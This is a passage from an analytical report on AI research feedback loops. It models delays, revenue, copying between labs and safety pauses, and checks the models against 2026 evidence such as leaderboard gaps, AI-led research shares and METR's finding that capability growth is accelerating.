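Because labs improve their systems in rounds, some time passes before an improvement helps a lab's own research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to a model of AI progress. With constant exponents and the notation of the earlier sections, his equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta c^{\lambda}\,A(t)^{-\beta}\,A(t-d)^{m\lambda}$$

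where *d* is the delay. Ideas get harder to find as soon as efficiency rises, so the factor with β uses the present level. The lab's AI researchers still run on older software, so the factor with *m*λ uses the level at time *t* − *d*.

Burtsev describes the loop with these quantities:

- **Gain** is how much better AI would raise research productivity if the lab could use it fully.
- **Closure** is the fraction of the gain that survives testing, human review and training and reaches the next model. A lab that employs many people can have high closure if they check and adopt AI's work efficiently. A highly automated lab can have low closure if much of its AI's work fails evaluation.
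- **Hardness** is how quickly research productivity falls as capability rises.

He multiplies gain by closure and divides by hardness to get a reproduction number, *R*. In the equation above, gain times closure is *m*λ and hardness is β, so *R* equals *m* × *r*, which also determines whether the loop accelerates when there is no delay. If *R* is above one, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. The delay affects only how fast this happens.

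Burtsev shows that even with unlimited research speed, a small advantage can grow by a factor of at most *R* during each delay. If *R* is 1.5 and the delay is six months, a lead measured in doublings grows at most 2.25-fold in a year. With a delay of three months, the maximum is about fivefold.

A shorter delay also speeds up a lab directly, because its AI researchers run on newer software. If efficiency grows at a steady rate *v* during the delay, research goes $e^{-m\lambda vd}$ times as fast as it would with no delay. Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5 and *m* is 1.5, so that *R* is 1.5, and that with no delay software efficiency would grow at eight times the rate that triples it in a year. With a six-month delay, *v* is about 2.9, or a 19-fold gain per year. Halving the delay raises *v* by 40 per cent to about 4.1, or a 60-fold gain per year. Doubling the lab's compute while keeping the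 six-month delay would raise *v* by only about 17 per cent.

At a slower pace of research, which would produce a threefold gain per year without any delay, halving the delay raises the growth rate by only 14 per cent. Short development cycles therefore help a lab most once it has automated its research. A follower with shorter cycles could then overtake a leader with the same number of chips.

To shorten its training cycles, a lab must use some of its software gains to make training runs faster instead of making models better. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model that includes this tradeoff, and the probabilities barely changed. Burtsev's delays, such as 0.3 years for secretive labs and 0.5 years for labs that share ideas, are illustrations, and he has no direct estimates of gain, closure or hardness.

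### Revenue that buys chips

Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better AI models raise income, and that income buys more chips. Their model can describe a whole economy or a single firm, with the firm's revenue replacing national income. A single firm can buy more chips without raising their price much, but a whole economy cannot.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), gives the condition for acceleration. The economists list the stocks a lab accumulates, such as algorithms, data, and chips for training, experiments and AI researchers. They build a table, or matrix, in which each entry is the percentage rise in additions to one stock when another stock grows by one per cent. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above one. This eigenvalue combines all the feedback loops,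 including those that pass through several stocks.

The condition becomes simple if AI does all the research, capability is proportional to effective compute, and a lab's spending on chips rises in proportion to its revenue. Leaving out data, it is

$$(1-s)\,r+y+y\,r>1$$

Here *s* is compute's weight in research, and *y* is the percentage rise in revenue from one per cent more effective compute. The first term is the software loop with chips held fixed. The term *y* covers revenue that pays for more training compute, which makes models better even if algorithms don't improve. The term *yr* covers revenue that pays for experiments and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

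With OpenAI's *r* of 0.96 and a compute weight of two thirds, the software loop contributes only 0.32, but progress still accelerates if *y* is above 0.35, which means that each doubling of effective compute raises revenue by more than about 27 per cent. At an *r* of 0.7, *y* must exceed 0.45, or about 37 per cent more revenue per doubling. A lab's progress can therefore accelerate even with an *r* below one, if better models bring in enough revenue.

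Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of around threefold a year for AI companies, and Davidson and Houlden put the growth of effective compute at about tenfold. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, *y* would be ln 3/ln 10, or 0.48, which is above both thresholds. The true value is probably lower, because some of the growth came from customers starting to use abilities that models already had. The loop is also slow, because it takes time to build data centres and supply them with power.

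#### What more customers are worth

Unlike software feedback alone, revenue can lengthen a leader's time lead. The follower repeats the leader's path only if it has as much compute at each stage as the leader had. But by the time the follower reaches a given capability, the leader is already selling something better, so the follower probably earns less from that capability than the leader did. It can then buy fewer chips than the leader could at that stage, and falls further behind.

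*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this rivalry with two AI firms. Each firm's profit grows exponentially with its own capability and shrinks exponentially with its rival's. The ratio of their profits is therefore more sensitive to the gap in capability than either firm's profit is to its own progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume this form for simplicity, so it isn't evidence of how readily real customers switch.

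More customers do not always mean faster research:

- **Serving customers takes chips.** If a lab cannot buy more chips quickly, each chip that answers customers' questions is unavailable for research. The extra revenue helps only once it has paid for more chips than the customers use.
- **Customers may want different abilities.** Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which have value in the wider economy. A lab could pull ahead in narrow capabilities while its revenue hardly changed.

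Because of these conditions, and because investors can fund a follower with few customers, a lab with more customers has a real but uncertain advantage. The size of that advantage depends on *y*, which nobody has measured for a single lab.

### Copying

The follower does not have to discover everything itself. It can read published papers, hire the leader's staff, train on the outputs of the leader's models, or obtain stolen code. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading and a following country in which this spread of knowledge closes a fixed share of the gap every month. The same equation works for two labs:

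$$\frac{dG}{dt}=v_L-v_F-\delta G$$

*G* is the gap, measured here in doublings of efficiency, $v_L$ is the leader's speed, $v_F$ is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the rate of copying. The gap moves towards a resting level where copying exactly offsets the leader's extra speed:

$$G^{*}=\frac{v_L-v_F}{\delta}$$

Suppose the leader's software efficiency triples each year, which is 1.58 doublings, and the follower's own research adds one doubling a year. At Gan's copying rate, the follower also closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month, an annual rate of about 1.28. The resting gap is then 0.58/1.28, or 0.46 doublings, so the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient and its time lead is about three and a half months. A leader that starts with a larger gap loses half the excess over the resting gap in about six and a half months. Halving the copying rate would double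 the resting gap.

If the leader automates its research and moves eight times as fast while the follower's own research stays the same, the resting gap grows to about nine doublings, or a factor of 570. The time lead grows much less, to about nine months. However fast the leader moves, the time lead can never settle above 1/δ, which is 9.4 months at this copying rate. Copying therefore makes the time lead depend on the labs' speeds, up to a fixed maximum, instead of staying constant as in the two-lab result. This is why Kokotajlo expected the time lead to shrink when projects share ideas.

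Copying also raises the bar for a growing ratio lead. A small lead grows only if

$$(\lambda-\beta)\,g>\delta$$

where *g* is the labs' growth rate. With λ at 0.5 and an *r* of 1.4, λ − β is about 0.14, so *g* must be above about 8.9 a year. Software would have to double every four weeks before the ratio lead started to grow, even though *r* is well above one. That is about the pace of a lab that moves eight times as fast as one whose software triples each year.

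Gan set the copying rate, rather than measuring it, to match an AI Futures Project estimate that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. In a simpler version of his model, copying would account for 94 per cent of the progress of a follower four months behind and 58 per cent for one eight months behind.

#### When both labs learn from each other

Copying in both directions can speed up the whole field. Burtsev shows that several labs can have a combined reproduction number above one even if each lab's own number is below one. Suppose two similar labs each have a number of 0.8 and gain 0.3 from the other's improvements. If both improve together, each round of improvement is 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1, times as large as the last, so progress accelerates. A gap between them shrinks to 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5, of its size each round, so it closes.

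Progress can therefore accelerate while the leader's lead, measured as a ratio, disappears. In Burtsev's simulations, three labs that share ideas freely take 2.8 years to go from roughly human-level to far more capable AI, compared with 6.1 years for three secretive labs, even though the sharing labs put in a fifth less effort. These figures depend on parameters he chose to illustrate the effect. If knowledge flows only from the leader to the follower, the combined number stays at 0.8 and the field does not accelerate.

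In Gan's model, halving the copying rate through better security lengthens the time a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped from 12 months to about 15. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as limits on chip sales might do, lengthens it to about 13.

### How fast a leader must keep moving

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several other American AI companies soon supported him. A leader that slows down alone loses some of its lead, but the loss is smaller at first because the follower relies on copying the leader. If the leader stops completely, the follower has less and less to copy as it approaches and must close the rest of the gap with its own slow research, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months in Gan's central case.

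A leader can slow down without being overtaken if it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because the resting level in the gap equation is not negative when $v_L$ is at least $v_F$. In Gan's central case, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Doubling the pace of research takes four times the compute, so the leader can match that pace with 0.13², or 1.7 per cent, of its full-speed research compute. The leader uses half of its compute for research at full speed, so the minimum is about 0.86 per cent of its total compute.

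This low figure depends on the follower copying most of what it knows. In the table, the follower is still six months behind, but its own research is stronger. The minimum shares in the last column come from Gan's formula.

| Copying's share of the follower's initial progress | Follower's own research relative to the leader's full speed | Months to catch up with a stopped leader | Minimum share of compute that the leader must use for research |
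|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 0.86% |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 3.6% |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 9% |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | 25% |
| 0%, with equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 | 50% |

A leader facing a rival with equal compute will eventually lose its lead if it slows down at all. Two companies that buy similar numbers of chips and hire from the same pool of researchers are probably closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. The catch-up time in the last row is shorter than the six-month lead because compute keeps growing, so the follower makes the same progress faster than the leader did.

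A leader can also stay ahead but have too small a lead to respond to a surprise. In Gan's central case, a leader that uses a quarter of its compute for safety and 0.5 per cent for research loses its lead after about 20 months. At 0.85 per cent for research, the follower catches up just as the leader reaches the final milestone, leaving no time to respond. At 5 per cent, the follower would always need at least four and a half months to catch up. A limit on monthly risk slows the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most capable, and leaves a lead of as little as a month and a half.

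The lead loses some of its value during a pause, even if both countries stop research. If they keep adding chips, the gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that secretly resumes research can close it faster. Catching up takes 12 months if it resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

#### When a leader would choose to wait

Gan takes the follower's behaviour as given, while Fudenberg and Koh ask what two profit-seeking firms would choose. In their model, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the more capable firm's systems get ahead of safety research, and more likely as the gap widens. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint is not. If the risk is high, the reverse is true. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

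Under restraint, the firm that is behind keeps racing. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A leader can give up its lead without any agreement or law requiring it, because a disaster would be worse for it than its rival's progress.

Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best systems. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a new capability becomes visible to the rival and starts to earn money. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead in secret before its rival responds, which makes breaking the pause more tempting.

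## Checking the prediction against evidence from the labs

The two-lab model makes testable predictions about what happens once AI systems do all the research on fixed compute. If *r* is above one after the corrections for scarce compute and AI labour, software progress should accelerate and the gap between the labs in ECI points should grow. If the corrected value is below one, progress should slow down, and the gap should come to depend on which lab has more compute.

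Real labs don't yet meet either condition. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so nobody has observed a leading lab working for long with fixed compute. People at AI companies also still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026.

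Even with the loop closed, we would learn *r* only slowly from the gap between two labs. In the earlier example with equal compute, the leader's initial lead of 4.5 ECI points grows to about 6.5 points after two years if *r* is 1.4 and shrinks to 3.2 points if *r* is 0.7. A single ordinary release can add a point, so a few releases could hide the difference. While people direct the research, the loop is weaker and the two paths separate even more slowly. Whatever *r* is, a gap can also close because the follower copies the leader or the leader decides to slow down.

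### Gaps between released models

The gaps between the leading labs' models were small in early 2026. The Arena leaderboard asks people to vote between two models' answers and turns the votes into Elo ratings. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the top-rated models in March 2026 came from Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its model's answer about 53 per cent of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek, at 1,424, would still win about 39 per cent of votes against Anthropic.

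Tests with right and wrong answers give similar results. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 59.9 on an index that combines several benchmarks, one point above OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Artificial Analysis, which compiles the index, had the two companies' newest models tied at 53 and Meta's best model at 48. It had changed some of the tests in between, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a clear lead in either set.

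By contrast, the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, widened. Stanford HAI puts the lead of the best closed model at 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. If these are percentages of Arena ratings, the lead grew from about 7 points to about 50, and at 50 points voters would prefer the closed model 57 per cent of the time. The rise looks large partly because the gap was almost zero in August 2024.

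Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied a longer stretch of Arena data, covering 422 models from 59 organisations. They compared the leader with lower-ranked models in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, over the 20th by 61 per cent and over the 50th by 66 per cent.

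Part of that fall could come from a longer list of models, since the 10th best of 300 will usually be closer to the top than the 10th best of 100. Raman and colleagues checked whether a few labs had filled the top places with many versions of their own models. They found 2.4 times as many developers within 100 points of the leader as before, so several labs did catch up or enter near the top. However, once two models both answer everyday questions well, voters can hardly tell them apart, even if one is a much better AI researcher.

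They also measured catching up directly. At each new release, a developer that was 10 points further behind the best rival in a category improved by 4.8 points more in that category. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to estimate it. It resembles the copying term in Gan's equation, but it isn't an estimate of the copying rate, because the calculation compares each developer with its own usual record in a category and counts releases instead of months.

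Their theory attributes convergence to diminishing returns, because a lagging developer still has easier improvements left to make. It does not include the possibility that a better model speeds up its owner's research. We would therefore expect the convergence from 2024 to 2026 if people and copied ideas drove progress in that period, and it is weak evidence about labs that have automated their research.

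### What released models hide

The feedback loop depends on the models a lab's own researchers use, and those researchers get new models before outside users do. Anthropic surveyed its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, a month before it published the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. While OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 internally, its researchers generated more than twice as much text and code per day with AI as they ever had with GPT-5.5.

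If two labs hold their models back for equally long, the gap between their release dates equals the leader's time lead. If the leader waits three months longer than the follower, the public record understates its lead by three months. This error matters more as progress speeds up, because at twice the old pace, three months contain what used to be six months of progress. A leader with safety concerns might wait longest when its lead is largest, and the labs would then appear to converge on the leaderboards.

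### How much research AI systems do

Anthropic measures AI-led research on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", an AI system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the work reached AL5.

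*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and grouped them into 542 types at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated Claude's contribution, so Anthropic's product was grading itself. The sample may also include work that staff took on only because agents made it easy, which raises the share without adding much to progress.

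A share of tasks also doesn't measure the rate of progress. Suppose the 26 per cent were a share of researchers' time, and those tasks now took no human time. If nothing else had changed, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. A share of 52 per cent would make it 2.1 times as fast, and 90 per cent would make it ten times as fast. Help with the remaining tasks adds to these figures, but most of the acceleration comes late, when few tasks still need a person.

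#### Results on real research tasks

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish real research tasks on their own. *Research acceleration* (2026), an OpenAI update from November, estimates that their success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. The writer Ramez Naam had judged OpenAI's results on such tasks to be flat in September 2026, before these figures were published.

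Agents still fail more than half the time on tasks of a few hours, although METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on its software tasks. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. That code helps determine how many AI researchers a lab can run on its chips.

Other tests suggest that AI helps most where results are easy to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, compared with 23 per cent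 for two people over about a week. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Finding new methods is harder for AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as a newly published one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result for a single technique, but together with the speed-up test it fits the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

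#### What researchers would give up for their agents

OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute running internal coding systems. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it cannot keep rising at this rate indefinitely because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. OpenAI cautions that such adoption figures do not measure research progress.

A survey in the November update is more useful, because it compares agents with the other inputs to research. OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. If researchers regard these two losses as equally bad, and research input follows the Cobb-Douglas formula with *s* as compute's weight, then

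$$0.7^{s}=0.6^{1-s},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\ln 0.6}{\ln 0.6+\ln 0.7}\approx0.59$$

This equals compute's share of OpenAI's 2024 budget when all salaries are included. The match may be a coincidence, but the survey and the budget are separate sources, and both suggest that compute matters somewhat more than labour. With that weight on compute, the corrected *r* stays below one even if software improves tenfold a year.

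The same answers can be used to estimate the value of the agents. Losing 30 per cent of compute would leave a team with $0.7^{0.59}$, or 81 per cent, of its research input, so the agents add about 23 per cent. A team would need about 67 per cent more staff to get the same gain from labour alone, much less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The questions were hypothetical, the answers came from one company, and a team that gave up staff would need time to reorganise. But respondents had to weigh the agents against something they value, which a question about personal productivity does not require.

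### Whether progress has sped up

The most direct evidence so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic from November 2026, which the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for the feedback loop). METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research probably explains most of the increase. It found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted part of the evidence.

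The doubling is larger than forecasters expected. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and experienced forecasters 8 per cent, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. METR's interval already extends to a tripling, though it is for capability, not effective compute.

However, the growth rate of capabilities has nearly doubled before without much help from AI. Ho, Denain and their co-workers found that this happened after April 2024, almost a year before coding agents were widely available. The absence of visible diminishing returns is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a very rapid rise in research input can hide the fact that ideas are getting harder to find.

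#### What a doubling would do to *r*

If the pace of capability growth doubles while compute growth stays the same, the pace of software progress must more than double, because compute also contributes to capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and software improved threefold, effective compute grew 13.5-fold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means squaring the annual growth factor, to about 182-fold. If training compute still grew 4.5-fold, software must have improved about 40-fold.

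The table shows this calculation for METR's central estimate and both ends of its interval. It divides the resulting software growth rate by 1.15, OpenAI's past growth in research input, and the last column applies the deduction for scarce compute with a weight of two thirds. These figures are illustrations for a lab whose staff and compute grow as OpenAI's did, not estimates for Anthropic.

| Capability growth, relative to the old pace | Yearly gain in software | *r* | After the deduction for compute |
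|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 times | 6.6-fold | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 times | 40-fold | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 times | 550-fold | 5.5 | 1.8 |

The bottom row is hard to believe, since the upper end of Ho's interval for software progress is 50-fold a year. If capabilities grew three times as fast, training compute or the value of each unit of it must have grown faster. Growth in compute alone is an equally implausible explanation for the central estimate, because compute would have had to grow about 60-fold in a year. Some mixture of causes is more likely, perhaps including new training methods that get more capability from the same effective compute.

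The central row puts the corrected value just above the threshold, but it leaves out research done by AI. If, within a single year, agents came to do the work of 67 per cent more staff, research input grew faster than the staff and chip figures suggest. In that case *r* is about 2.8 and the corrected value about 0.93, below the threshold. With a compute weight of 0.59 instead of two thirds, the corrected value rises to about 1.1. METR's finding is good evidence that AI now speeds up research, and a reason to raise estimates of *r*, but it is not enough to tell whether the loop would sustain itself without more chips.

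### Updating the estimate of *r*

A reader who wants to revise *r* as new figures appear can repeat this calculation for one lab at a time:

1. Find how many ECI points the lab's best model gained over a year and divide by 6.5. This gives the growth rate of effective compute.
2. Subtract the growth rate of training compute. The remainder is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. A lab that gains 15 points in a year in which its training compute grows 4.5-fold has a remainder of about 0.8, or a 2.2-fold gain.
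3. Estimate the growth of research input over the same year, including the compute that runs AI researchers. If a lab publishes only its total research spending, subtract the growth in the prices of staff and chips.
4. Divide the second result by the third. If software progress itself sped up during the year, the answer is too low.
5. Multiply by labour's weight to allow for scarce compute, and then by *m* to allow for the labour that better software supplies.

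Step 3 needs care when labs change what their researchers do. OpenAI reports that the time its staff spent on safety and alignment research grew by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, partly because researchers moved over from other work. If a calculation counts the researchers who moved as working on efficiency, it overstates the growth of research input and underestimates *r*.

The table lists the figures that would move the estimate most. Each row assumes that everything else stays the same.

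| Figure to watch | Where it comes from | Effect on the estimate if it rises faster |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of a lab's best model | Epoch AI | Raises *r* |
| Training compute of new models | Outside estimates, scarce since 2024 | Lowers *r*, because software explains less of the gain |
| Research staff and experimental compute | Partial figures from labs and Epoch AI | Lowers *r* |
| Compute that runs AI researchers | OpenAI gives growth but not the level | Lowers *r* |
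| Success on research tasks lasting several hours | OpenAI | Leaves *r* alone, but suggests a higher *m* |
| Share of research that AI leads | Anthropic | Leaves *r* alone, but brings the closed loop nearer |

The best test of the competitive prediction would compare two labs with known and similar compute. If the gap between their internal models, in ECI points, kept growing for a year or more after both had automated most of their research, a corrected *r* above one would be the simplest explanation. If the gap instead followed a change in their relative compute, the corrected *r* would probably be below one. Outsiders could see either pattern only if the labs published their compute and the scores of their unreleased models. The proposed trials with randomly assigned compute would help estimate the weight in step 5.

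#### Common misreadings

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic writes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Counting the code as research output would make *r* far too high. Counting it as labour would make *r* too low, because an eightfold gain in labour, with a weight of one third, would double research input and seem to explain METR's doubling by itself.

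Faster progress while compute is rising is not evidence that *r* is above one either. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and a lab's research input has been growing 3.2-fold a year, so its software improves about 1.8-fold a year. If the lab raises more money and its research input starts to grow tenfold a year, its software will eventually improve 3.2-fold a year. The lab's progress speeds up and a rival without the money falls behind, but the feedback loop would still fade if the lab stopped adding chips.
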